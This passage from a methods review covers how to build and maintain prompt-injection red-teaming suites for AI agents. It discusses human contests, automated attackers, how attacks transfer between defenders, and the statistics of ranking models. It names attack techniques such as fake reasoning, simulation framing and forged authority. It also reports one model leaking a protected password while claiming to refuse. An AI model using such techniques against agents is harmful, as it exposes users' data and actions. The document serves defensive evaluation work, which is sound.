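The evidence is thinner for questions written by people. On two rounds of a test written against RoBERTa, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored near chance. But only two of the models Phang and colleagues studied had been targets for human writers, and they don't draw a strong conclusion from those two.

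These were small models answering reading questions, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to agents, but the later agent contests also found that attacks generally work best on the model they came from. In both fields, tests built on weak models also go out of date. RoBERTa answered 58% of the questions written against BiDAF correctly, close to human readers' 63%, and Opus 4.5 resisted every attack found on Qwen3 VL.

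### Human breadth and uneven effort

People bring techniques that a program may take a long time to find. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's researchers hadn't seen the fake chain-of-thought attack until it was devised by GPT-Red, which later outdid people on a replica of a 2025 contest. But imitating a model's reasoning was already a common strategy in the spring 2025 contest, and in the indirect contest it had the highest success rate of the strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

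The contests also cover a broad range of targets. In the indirect contest, the best strategies for tool use, coding and computer use were almost entirely different, so a suite with only one kind of agent would have missed many of them.

The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the competition had fewer independent attackers than participants. The most widely applicable attack presented the conversation as a simulation, and with small changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all 63 versions of it in the suite. As with the automated attackers, the number of successful attacks is much larger than the number of techniques people found.

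Prizes also affect which attacks people look for. The first contest paid for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model. Paying for the number of successes encourages people to reword an attack that already works, while paying for being first encourages them to try something new or take on a harder model. It is hard to tell from the published results which incentive had more effect.

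Effort differed between models as well. Each participant in the indirect contest saw the models under random names, so people couldn't single out a famous one, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and a model's success rate. But the number of attempts varied more, with about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Opus 4.5. At the models' respective success rates, people needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini and 200 against Opus, so the extra attempts went to the model that already yielded more successful attacks.

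A new model can look safer than it is on a replayed suite, but more vulnerable than it is if it joins a live contest late. OpenAI's o3 joined the first contest after participants had already worked out what succeeded on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised its ASR.

### Cost and incentives

Prizes came to about $3 per recorded success in the first contest and $5 in the second. That is cheap for human work, but it excludes the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging appeals. The figures also average over models that are easy and hard to attack, so a sponsor who mainly wants attacks on the most robust model pays for many attacks on weaker ones.

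Individual earnings seem modest. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a Bosnian-language profile of Gray Swan, describes a security engineer who started for fun, took on more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. Contests can get a lot of skilled work for little money as long as people enjoy it, but enjoyment is an unreliable basis for a suite that needs new attacks every few months.

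On its page for the 2025 challenge, *Agent Red Teaming*, Gray Swan told participants that it didn't train its defences on their attacks. But according to Forbes, the company uses Arena data to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter it sells. The two statements may refer to different contests or periods. A tester evaluating an agent protected by Cygnal would need to check whether the filter was trained on Arena attacks before treating them as new to it. Results from Shade and an Arena suite may also not be independent.

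### The October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with a $300,000 contest in indirect prompt injection. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. New scenarios were due each week until November 2, so participants couldn't spend the whole contest refining attacks on the same few cases.

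The relaunch responds partly to a shortage of attackers. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that setting up attacks on agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The new site offers beginners' challenges between the big contests, training certificates and a route to paid testing work. If these bring in people with different backgrounds, the attacks could become more varied, though a larger prize might just as well attract the same few experts.

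Fredrikson also said that every model on the public Arena is a "guardrailed" version. If the guardrails include the vendors' filters, which Dziemian and colleagues had asked vendors to turn off, the new success rates will be closer to what users of the finished products face but won't be comparable with the earlier rates. A lower rate for a company's latest model could then be due to the filter rather than the model.

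Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own comparisons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. No plausible selection effect would explain the gap between Google's models and Nvidia's. But the order of Google's two models could be due to selection alone if some of the attacks came from contests that included only one of them.

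## Testing whether a result holds for other defenders

A suite of stored attacks favours defenders that were not used to collect them. One way to avoid this bias is to write new attacks against every defender under the same rules. Jain and colleagues did this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using 21 scenarios and three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), each of which served as both attacker and defender.

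### Fifteen rounds against a defender without memory

In each trial, or "battle", the attacking model writes the part of the scenario that an outsider controls, such as a vendor's email or an author's reply to reviewers. The defender responds, and ordinary code checks the response for one violation, such as printing a protected password. If the attack fails, the attacker sees the response and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender starts each round in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier rounds. It also has no tools, so the benchmark measures only the text a model writes, not the actions an agent takes.

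Jain and colleagues ran five battles for each combination of scenario, attacker and defender, for a total of 945. In the first round, the attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time according to the abstract presented at the ICML 2026 conference, or 7.9% to 16.8% according to a later version of the full paper. The abstract's percentages correspond to 121 successes and the paper's to 108. The difference of 13 equals the number of battles that, according to the paper, stopped early on an event its main scoring rule doesn't count as a success. The figures below come from the full paper unless noted otherwise.

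Most of the gain over 15 rounds seems to come from learning, not just repetition. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers that had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see this history won none of 36.

The abstract also reports that the three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone (2.2 times in the full paper). This is weaker evidence for variety than it sounds, because three attackers fought three times as many battles as one, and "distinct" only excludes identical texts, of which there were none. Counting scenarios is more informative. Opus alone broke at least one defender in 13 scenarios, and adding the other two attackers raised this to 15.

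Even that small gain may be partly luck. One of the two scenarios Opus missed involves a merchant in a game. Opus lost all five of its battles against the Gemini defender there, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini won nine of ten. In a later experiment, Opus won 10 of 15 battles against the same defender in the same scenario. Five battles are too few to show that an attacker can't beat a defender in a given scenario.

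### Similar totals, different weaknesses

Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates overall, but individual scenarios looked very different. The team reran two of the most lopsided scenarios with new battles:

| Scenario | Battles per defender | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 315 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Secret from another user's session | 15 | 60% | 7% | 7% |
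| The same, new battles | 60 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Forged reviewer scores | 15 | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| The same, new battles | 60 | 0% | 2% | 43% |

In the session-secret scenario, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password. In one battle, Opus declined to share credentials but then printed the password while explaining how to encode it. In the other scenario, the defender decides whether to accept a paper, and Gemini often treated "corrected" scores from the paper's author as accurate.

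The reruns were necessary because the original gap could have arisen by chance. If two defenders were equally vulnerable, a gap as large as 60% against 7% in 15 battles each would appear about once in 200 comparisons. But 21 scenarios and three pairs of defenders allow 63 comparisons, so one such gap would not be very surprising. Seeing it again in new battles is much stronger evidence that the defenders differ.

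Jain and colleagues used Kendall's $W$ to measure how much the scenarios agree about which defender is most vulnerable. $W$ is 1 if every scenario ranks the defenders identically and 0 if there is no agreement. It was 0.13 (0.21 in the abstract). Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each ranking is based on 15 battles per defender, but the reruns show that some of it is real.

With so little agreement, the overall ranking depends on which scenarios are in the suite and how the tester scores them. This table counts the successful attacks on each defender under several reasonable choices:

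| Choice | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 scenarios, 15 rounds | 25 | 30 | 53 |
| Without the session-secret scenario | 16 | 29 | 52 |
| Without a support-ticket scenario | 17 | 17 | 44 |
| Stopping after 10 rounds | 23 | 21 | 41 |
| Counting forbidden text anywhere in the output | 48 | 34 | 70 |

Gemini comes last in every row, so the benchmark probably supports ranking it last in these scenarios. The order of Opus and GPT-5.4 changes with choices a designer might make without much thought. The broader scoring rule in the last row mainly adds cases from two scenarios. In some of these cases, the defender only repeated text the attacker had supplied, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the definition.

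### How much an attacker loses away from home

The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* adapt to whichever defender they face. With attackers trained beforehand, the tester also has to find out how much of their success depends on having been trained against that defender. An attacker-by-defender matrix helps with this. It gives the attack success rate for each pair, with attackers as rows and defenders as columns.

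The idea comes from research on games. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents together, repeated the training with different random seeds, and then paired up agents from separate runs. They summarised the result as a relative loss,

$$\frac{D-O}{D},$$

where $D$ is the mean score of agents that trained together and $O$ is the mean score of agents that didn't. For red-teaming, $D$ is the mean success rate of matched attackers and $O$ that of unmatched ones. A loss of 0 means that training on a defender gives no special advantage against it, and a loss of 1 means that attackers are useless against every other defender.

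In a game of laser tag, agents scored 30.44 with their training partners and 20.03 with partners from other runs, a relative loss of 0.34. On a larger map, the loss was 0.72. The training runs differed only in their seed, so overfitting can appear even when the opponents share the same design. In two other games the loss was close to zero, presumably because players had little need to coordinate.

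Training against a mixture of policies reduced the loss on the larger map from 0.72 to 0.15. On the smaller map, the score with training partners fell slightly, from 30.44 to 28.20, but the score with unfamiliar partners rose from 20.03 to 26.63. Wallace and colleagues used the same remedy when they trained GPT-Red against many defenders, but the evidence from laser tag is much clearer.

The relative loss has a useful property when the matrix is square, with exactly one attacker trained on each defender. Suppose that the success rate of attacker $i$ against defender $j$ is

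$$p_{ij} = \mu + a_i + d_j + m\,[i=j],$$

where $\mu$ is a common baseline, $a_i$ the general strength of the attacker, $d_j$ the general weakness of the defender and $m$ the bonus for a matched pair. (The bracket equals 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise.) Every attacker and every defender carries the same weight in $D$ as in $O$, so their general strengths and weaknesses cancel, and $D-O$ is exactly $m$.

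This comparison is unreliable if the tester includes defenders that no attacker trained on. RL-Hammer's attackers averaged 87% against their own targets and 26% against other models, a loss of 0.70. But the 26% includes two easy defenders, GPT-4o-mini and the 70B version of Meta SecAlign, which none of the seven attackers trained on. Without those two, the unmatched average drops to 15% and the loss rises to 0.83.

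Stored attacks can go into a matrix too. Jain and colleagues replayed the attacker's texts from 62 successful battles, unchanged and in order, three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the original defender and 11.8% of trials against the other defenders. The loss is 0.82 if every sequence counts equally and 0.72 if every cell of the matrix does. The two figures differ because most of the sequences came from battles against Gemini.

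Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other, which an average doesn't show. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, slightly more often than on GPT-5.4 itself, but sequences that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114 trials.

### An example with a fourth defender

Suppose a tester trains attacker A on defender 1, B on defender 2 and C on defender 3, then runs all three against a new defender, 4. The success rates are invented and given in percent. Bold marks the pairs in which an attacker faces the defender it was trained on.

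| Attacker | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60** | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 30 | **50** | 20 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 40 | **70** | 30 |
| Strongest attack | 60 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Strongest unmatched attack | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

For the first three defenders, $D$ is 60 and $O$ is 140/6, or about 23.3, so the relative loss is $(60-23.3)/60 \approx 0.61$.

Defender 4 looks safest and defender 3 looks worst if we rank them by the strongest attack, but defender 3 looks safest if we rank them by the strongest unmatched attack.

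Ranking defenders by the strongest attack is unfair because defenders 1 to 3 each faced an attacker trained on them and defender 4 didn't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. They liken a mismatch to comparing one medical treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. The 70% for defender 3 estimates how often an attacker succeeds after training on that model. The 30% for defender 4 estimates how often attacks developed on other models succeed against it. A larger sample would make both estimates more precise, but they still wouldn't be comparable.

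Comparing defenders only on unmatched attackers is also uneven. Defenders 1 to 3 each face two attackers, while defender 4 faces three and so has an extra chance of a bad result. The two attackers also differ among defenders 1 to 3. Attacker C is the strongest against unmatched defenders, and defender 3 is the only one that doesn't face it.

The replayed sequences have the same problem. After excluding sequences found on the defender under test, the success rate was 2.7% against Opus and 40.3% against Gemini, but the two rates come from different sets of attacks. Most of the sequences replayed against Opus had previously succeeded against Gemini, while all of those replayed against Gemini had succeeded against the two more robust models. It is better to compare two defenders on attacks found on neither. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 1 of 36 trials against Opus and 26 of 36 against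 Gemini, which suggests that the difference is real.

Even a fair comparison of this kind measures only how well attacks transfer between defenders. In the invented table, the matched attacker's success rate exceeds the unmatched average by 35 points on defender 1, 20 on defender 2 and 55 on defender 3. Defender 4 has no matched attacker, and the average success rate against it is 20%. If training an attacker on it added 20 points, defender 4 would be the safest of the four at 40%, but if training added 55, it would be the least safe at 75%. The increase can't be calculated from the existing table, so the tester has to train a fourth attacker.

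### The same adaptation budget for every defender

Training that fourth attacker settles the matter only if it gets the same chance as the other three. The budget includes more than the number of queries:

- the weights or strategy library from which the attacker starts
- the number of training queries, and what the attacker sees after each one
- the number of separate training runs, and the rule for choosing which attacker to keep
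- the number of attempts per scenario in the final test

An attacker's starting weights can bias a comparison between defenders, which is easy to overlook. Yin and colleagues trained their main attacker entirely against OpenAI models. If a tester used it as the common starting point for comparing an OpenAI model with a Claude model, equal training from then on would still leave it with more training against OpenAI's models.

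Attackers given the same number of queries can also learn very different amounts. In *Climbing the Hill*, the sequence of targets determined whether the attacker became strong or never succeeded. A fair procedure therefore fixes both the number of queries and the rule for choosing intermediate targets. If training ends without a success, the tester should report that the attacker never started learning, since a 0% success rate alone would look like a measurement of the defender's robustness.

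The attacker's budget can also be measured in money, which may be more realistic but favours expensive models. If a developer charges ten times as much per query, the attacker gets a tenth as many queries for the same budget. Reporting attack success by both number of queries and money spent avoids having to choose.

Comparing defenders at a single cut-off is risky, whatever unit the cut-off is measured in. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, every defender got the same 15 rounds, but the curve was still rising when the battles stopped, and Opus and GPT-5.4 had swapped ranks since round 10. The whole curve shows whether a ranking depends on where the tester stopped. It should cover training as well as attempts, since one extra stage of training took Yin and colleagues' attacker from 35.5% to 82.3% on Muse Spark 1.2.

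Giving attackers the same budget against every defender doesn't guarantee that each defender is tested equally hard, because the attackers' training method may suit one defender's weaknesses better than another's. Changing the budget can't correct for that. Using two or three quite different kinds of attacker, each with the same budget for every defender, partly addresses the problem.

### What to hold out

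Adapting an attacker to every defender takes a lot of resources, and it is impossible for models that don't exist yet, so testers also want to know how far an existing result carries over to other defenders. They can test this by holding something back while they build the suite and train the attackers. The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| New element | What the tester holds out | What a pass shows |
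|---|---|---|
| Scenario | User tasks and attacker goals, not just some pairings of them | The attacker learned more than its training cases |
| Technique | Every attack that uses it, in any wording | The result doesn't depend on one kind of trick |
| Harness | A different set of tools, system message, memory and sampling settings | The weakness isn't confined to one set-up |
| Model version | The next release, with the suite fixed beforehand | The suite can follow this model through an update |
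| Model family | All of one developer's models, including as judges and in choosing scenarios | The result isn't specific to one developer's training |
| Type of defence | All defences that work by the same mechanism | The attack exploits something that different mechanisms have in common |

The tester should decide in advance what counts as a pass. An attacker could pass if its success rate is well above that of a static template and an untrained attacker on the same held-out defender. A ranking could pass if its order stays the same. A failed attack remains ambiguous in all six tests.

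**Scenarios.** A random split of AgentDyn's cases would put the same tasks and goals in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole domains avoids this. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on GitHub scenarios alone, so its success against Terra in the other two domains is good evidence about new scenarios, but not about other models, because the attacker had trained on Terra.

Jain and colleagues show that a result can depend on the attack technique. They added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to trust the original material over any later addition that contradicts it. Over six scenarios, this cut the attackers' successes from 110 of 270 battles to 70. Successes fell from 23 of 90 to none in two scenarios that rely on false authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the session-secret scenario. The defence would therefore have looked perfect in a suite built only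 from false-authority attacks.

**Harnesses.** The same team ran an open competition in which participants wrote software around one fixed model, gpt-oss-20b. Attack success rates ranged from 5.7% for the best defending harness to 32.2% for the worst. The three frontier models, all run in one harness, were only 9 points apart. This suggests that a harness is a much bigger change than its place in the table implies, but it doesn't prove that harnesses matter more than models, because the two tests used different attackers.

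An attacker's success may depend on whether the defender remembers earlier rounds. An Opus attacker won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that kept no memory between rounds, and 17 against defenders that remembered the conversation. With instructions written for a defender with memory, it won only 8. Tailoring the instructions this way apparently made the attacker worse, although the samples are small.

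Sampling settings are also part of the harness. On 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, barely changed the average single-attempt success rate (ASR@1) except at the highest settings. But it greatly changed how the chance of success was distributed across the prompts. Two harnesses with the same ASR@1 can therefore differ considerably in ASR@10.

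Testing the suite on another version of the same model is the least demanding test that involves a new model, because versions usually share much of their training. The attacker trained on Muse Spark 1.2 passed this test on version 1.3. A low attack success rate is hard to interpret if the developer trained the new version on attacks from the suite.

**Model families.** Keeping a model family out completely is surprisingly hard. Jain and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini to decide which scenarios were suitably difficult, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced which weaknesses the benchmark covers. GPT-5.4 was new to the benchmark but came from a family already used to select its scenarios. Of the six untrained targets in *Climbing the Hill*, GPT-6 Luna comes from the developer of all three training targets, and Qwen3.6 27B belongs to the same family as the attacker. The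 other four are a cleaner test, and the attacker passed it on all of them.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran a larger test across model families, using jailbreaks instead of injections. They paired attackers and targets in more than 600 combinations and recorded the best result of four attack methods for each pair. Success depended mainly on the gap between the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and it dropped quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. They then fitted a curve to the targets in one family and tested it on targets outside that family.

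The curve from the Qwen2.5 family predicted the results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models well. Curves from other families did less well, and nobody could have known beforehand which family would predict best. Four early Llama models were also much more robust than their general ability would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues advise caution in comparing families because safety training differs between them.

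**Types of defence.** An attacker trained on bare models gets no practice against filters or programs that fix the agent's plan in advance. In RL-Hammer, an attacker trained without any detector usually evaded two purpose-built detectors but rarely evaded GPT-4o-mini. The success of *Climbing the Hill* against SecOPD is limited evidence that attacks work across types of defence, because SecOPD trains the model to resist injections and the GPT-5.6 models had also had such training. Testing fixed-plan defences may also require new scenarios.

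Tests that change one thing at a time can miss the effects of combinations, such as GPT-6 Luna with the shopping scenarios, where the attacker did far worse than on GitHub. A tester with a new defender should run the old and new scenarios on it, and the new scenarios on an old defender, to see which change made the difference.

### Defenders as the sample

What counts as the sample depends on the claim. If the claim is about Terra on scenarios like AgentDyn's, the sample is the set of scenarios, and 560 is a respectable number even after allowing for repeated tasks and goals. A claim about models in general depends instead on how many defenders were tested, which is rarely more than ten.

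In *Climbing the Hill*, the six untrained targets had ASR@10s between 21.8% and 95.4%, with an average of 51.6%. Treating all 3,360 test cases as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 53% for that average. If the six defenders are the sample instead, the standard deviation is 32 points, the standard error is $32/\sqrt{6} \approx 13$, and the interval is about 18% to 85%.

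Testers also usually want to know how vulnerable the next model will be, rather than the average across many models. If the next model is a random draw from the same population as the first six, there is a one-in-seven chance that it will be more vulnerable than all of them and the same chance that it will be less vulnerable than all of them. With $n$ defenders, the chance that the next one falls outside the observed range is $2/(n+1)$. Getting this down to one in ten takes 19 defenders.

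The estimate of nineteen defenders is optimistic because it assumes new models are random draws. New models tend to be more robust than old ones, and testers choose defenders that are cheap and easy to access.

Related models add less information than their number suggests. If $n$ defenders come in families of $k$, and the correlation between members of a family is $\rho$, the sample is worth about

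$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent defenders. Twelve models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about 3.5. The value of 0.8 is invented, but there is some evidence that such correlations are high. An RL-Hammer attacker trained on the 8B version of Meta SecAlign did equally well on the 70B version. In Jain and colleagues' competition, the scenarios that were hard or easy for the organisers' own harness were almost exactly those that were hard or easy for the other 20, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The harnesses differed greatly in how often they failed but hardly at all in where. Twenty-one harnesses around one model are a poor substitute for 21 models.

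A bootstrap can account for families by drawing them at random with replacement, keeping all the models and results in each, recalculating the average or ranking, and repeating this thousands of times. Drawing individual test cases instead would produce intervals that are far too narrow. The method needs a reasonable number of families. With only three, there are ten possible combinations, and one resample in nine contains the same family three times. In that case, listing the results by family without an interval is more honest.

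Jain and colleagues used a similar method for their replayed attacks, resampling whole attack sequences, each with all its repeats and targets. Their 95% interval for transfer between defenders is 7.3% to 17.2%. This interval applies to other sequences found in the same way on the same three models, but not to a fourth model.

### Separating luck from fit

The relative loss compresses the whole matrix into one number. With enough data, a tester can instead estimate how well each attacker suits each defender. A common approach models the log-odds of success, because adding points to a percentage can push it past 100:

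$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + a_i + d_j + m\,[\text{matched}] + g_{ij}.$$

The first four terms mean the same as before, but are now on the log-odds scale. The new term, $g_{ij}$, is the interaction, which is how much better or worse attacker $i$ does against defender $j$ than their general strength and any matching would predict. A tester can rank defenders using any decent set of attackers if the interactions are small, but if they are large, the ranking depends on which attackers are in the set.

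In the invented example, attacks on the first three defenders succeed at average rates of 37%, 37% and 33%, so these defenders seem about equally robust. Nearly all the variation in the table comes from how attackers and defenders are paired. In the published matrix in *Adaptive Adversaries*, by contrast, the attackers varied more than the defenders did. Opus won 17% of its battles as attacker and GPT-5.4 only 5%. Pairing also mattered for Gemini, which as attacker beat itself in 24 of 105 battles but each of the others in only 7. An attacker can evidently do especially well against a particular defender without having trained on it.

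If a matrix has one attacker per defender and the attacker trained on defender 3 scores 70%, the tester can't tell whether defender 3 is easy to learn or that particular run happened to find a good strategy. In RL-Hammer, different seeds did produce different strategies. Training three attackers on each defender, with different seeds, would show how much attackers with the same target vary, and the tester could compare that variation with the differences between targets. This would triple the amount of training. For the same total number of runs, three on each of four defenders are probably more useful than one on each of twelve if the aim is to compare those four, but more defenders are better if the aim is to generalise to new models.

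### Worst cases and uncertain rankings

An average success rate can hide the worst case. Panfilov and colleagues report the highest success rate against each target because one strong attacker is enough to break an application. The same reasoning applies to scenarios. The overall success rate of 7.9% against Opus would do little to reassure someone deploying it as a coding assistant with other users' secrets in its context.

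The worst-case rate among many noisy results tends to be too high, because choosing the highest result selects for bad luck as well as real weakness. *Adaptive Adversaries* ran new battles for both of its lopsided scenarios, and the rates fell somewhat, from 60% to 50% for Opus and from 53% to 43% for Gemini. Reporting the rate from the new battles avoids this bias. The worst-case rate also rises with the number of attackers, so it is comparable only between defenders that faced the same number.

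The scenario with the highest attack success rate may also not be the one with the worst outcome. GPT-5.4 did worst in the support-ticket scenario, where attackers succeeded in 13 of 15 battles. The scoring rule there counts an attack as successful if any drafted reply contains a forbidden referral code, even a reply addressed to the attacker. Most people would worry more about a password leaking half as often. A report of the worst case should therefore describe the attacker's goal.

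Rankings also need a statement of uncertainty, which confidence intervals around each score don't directly provide. The tester can recalculate the ranking in every bootstrap sample and count how often each defender comes first. Treating the battles as independent gives Opus about a three-in-four chance of being safer than GPT-5.4. Resampling whole scenarios, which is more appropriate for a claim about similar scenarios, lowers this to about two in three. Gemini does worse than either of the others in roughly 95% of such samples. A published ranking of these three models should therefore put Gemini last and leave Opus and GPT-5.4 tied. This ranking applies only to the three attackers tested, because resampling scenarios doesn't account for other attackers.

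## Assembling and maintaining a suite

A developer who ships a new model every few months needs a suite that outlasts any single model. The main cases from 2025 and 2026 supply parts for such a suite, but none is complete.

| Case | What others could reuse | Defenders that shaped it | Source of variety | Held out | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve re-tested defences | Search and training methods | Each defence in turn | A database of different candidates, plus human attackers | Little, since the search restarts for each scenario | No known public code for the search |
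| RL-Hammer and PISmith | Weights, prompt templates, logs | One robust model per attacker, usually (RL-Hammer adds an easy one) | Rewards for varied text, or an entropy bonus | Tasks, and other models for RL-Hammer | Other teams have rerun both |
| GPT-Red | Weights, stored attacks | OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 | Many defenders with different strengths | Stronger attacks, whole datasets, agentic coding | OpenAI |
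| *Climbing the Hill* | Weights from each stage | GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | PISmith's entropy bonus | Two task domains, AgentDojo, six models | Anyone (public code) |
| PIMiner | Strategy files | Two OpenAI and two Claude models | A new file for each new mechanism | 51 scenarios, several models | Anyone (public code) |
| PIPETTE | Successful attacks, for training defenders | The model it will later harden | A bonus for new techniques | AgentDojo tasks, three kinds of attack | Code promised on publication |
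| Indirect injection contest | 2,679 human-written attacks | 13 models | Hundreds of participants | Two later models | 95 attacks public, the rest restricted |

Pooling these attackers would add less variety than the number of rows suggests. GPT-Red and the main attacker from *Climbing the Hill* were trained only on OpenAI models, as was half of PIMiner's library. A suite made from these three could test OpenAI's models harder than anyone else's.

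### A procedure and the evidence for it

In the table below, "evidence" means an experiment or proof supports the step, and "judgement" means the step seems sensible but nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down what the attacker can edit, see and query | Evidence: extra knowledge and feedback change success rates |
| 2. Spread scenarios over goals and entry points | Evidence that weaknesses differ between them, judgement on the proportions |
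| 3. Combine static, frozen, adapted and human attackers | Evidence that they find different failures, judgement on the mix |
| 4. Record the defender behind every item | Evidence: attacks usually work best on the model they came from |
| 5. Check the judges and measure completed user tasks | Evidence: grading errors and useless agents both distort scores |
| 6. Split by technique and defender family | Evidence that results often fail to carry over, judgement on where to split |
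| 7. Limit what anyone learns from the sealed test | Proof, under conditions that a suite only partly meets |
| 8. Adapt an attacker to each release with an equal budget | Evidence: retraining reveals weaknesses that frozen attackers miss |
| 9. Keep a fixed core of items across versions | Judgement |
| 10. Retire items from the score but keep replaying them | Judgement |

### Choosing scenarios and attackers

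The threat model should cover how the tester builds the attacks as well as how the final test works. PIMiner's attacker sees the agent's output at every step while building its library. According to Wang and colleagues, it sees only the agent's last output and whether the attack worked in the final test. The threat model should also define "adaptive". *PIPETTE* separates knowing how a defence works from revising the attack text after each attempt, and an attacker can do either without the other.

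A tester might build the suite as a grid that crosses four attack goals (stealing data, moving money, deleting files and running code) with five entry points (emails, web pages, files, calendar entries and text the user pastes in). Ten scenarios in each of the 20 cells would make a suite of 200. Having the same number of scenarios in every cell is a reasonable default, though a developer who knows how people use the product could weight the cells by use or potential harm.

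A suite that leaves out an entry point can miss a problem that training has created. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case from Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in pasted text. A suite that tested only tool results would have shown only the improvement.

The four kinds of attacker serve different purposes. Static attacks take few resources to replay, frozen attackers can write attacks for new scenarios, and adapted attackers look for weaknesses specific to the current model. People can also question the scenarios themselves. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes three choices that shape a human exercise: who takes part, how much access they get and what guidance they receive. It also describes using the findings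 as input for automated tests, which is a good way to get lasting value from expensive human work.

A strong general attacker can still miss attacks that would work. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating turns of the conversation, the model survived in only 36%. A suite should therefore include some runs limited to a single technique. Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red easy to steer with examples or general guidance, so limiting an attacker this way may not require extra training.

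### What to record and check

Each item's record should name not just the attack method but also the defender the attack was developed on, including its model version and harness. *Heads of Security* shows attacks by two RL-Hammer attackers on the same two goals. The one trained against SecAlign wrote long, repetitive text, while the one trained against the paper's own defence wrote shorter text claiming that the necessary permissions were already in place. Two goals are a small sample, but labelling both sets of attacks only as "RL-Hammer" would hide this difference.

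The record should also list the item's technique labels, every defender used to select it, the judge's version and everyone who has received the attack. Keeping the full transcript lets the tester re-grade the run without repeating it.

Attacks from the whole training run are also worth keeping, because early ones may use techniques that the final attacker has abandoned. *PIPETTE* points out that studies that focus only on attacking usually discard these earlier attacks and test the final attacker, whereas developers who want training data collect successful attacks throughout the run.

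A person should check the failures a judge records as well as the successes. Suppose a judge records 20 successes in 1,000 runs. The reviewer can check all 20, but should also read perhaps 100 of the 980 failures. If one of those 100 was actually a success, the judge has probably missed about ten in total, half as many as it found. Timeouts and other technical errors belong in a separate count because they aren't evidence about robustness.

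The tester should also report completed user tasks, because an agent that stops as soon as it sees suspicious text prevents the theft but leaves the bill unpaid.

### Three sets, split by technique and family

A random split puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets. Splitting by technique and by defender family gives a harder test. The tester also needs a third set for choosing between attackers, because choosing them by their test scores can overfit to the test set, just as training on it can.

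| Set | Contents | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Common techniques, defenders from several families | Attacker builders and model developers, in full |
| Development | Other techniques, one further family | The suite team, in full |
| Sealed | Techniques and a family found in neither other set | The suite team in full, developers only as a brief verdict |

Splitting a suite by technique is awkward because attacks combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis list 34 techniques in their taxonomy and report that the median hand-collected template uses three. If a tester holds out 7 of the 34 and each attack uses three at random, about half of all attacks contain at least one held-out technique and have to stay out of the training set. Real attacks favour some techniques heavily, so the tester should count how many attacks use each one before deciding which to hold out.

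The sealed set should also include familiar techniques on the new family and new techniques on a familiar family, so the tester can tell which change caused a surprising result.

The sealed set becomes training data once it is used to improve an attacker. Wang and colleagues suggest that PIMiner's users may want to add what the system learns during testing to its strategy library. That makes sense for finding more vulnerabilities, but the next test then needs new scenarios.

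### What repeated testing gives away

A model can overfit a sealed set without training on it. If a tester reports a score after every change, the developer can keep the changes that lowered the attack success rate and drop the others. Some of those changes will have helped only by chance on these scenarios. Similarly, a tester who picks the attacker with the best result on the sealed set will overestimate how well it works.

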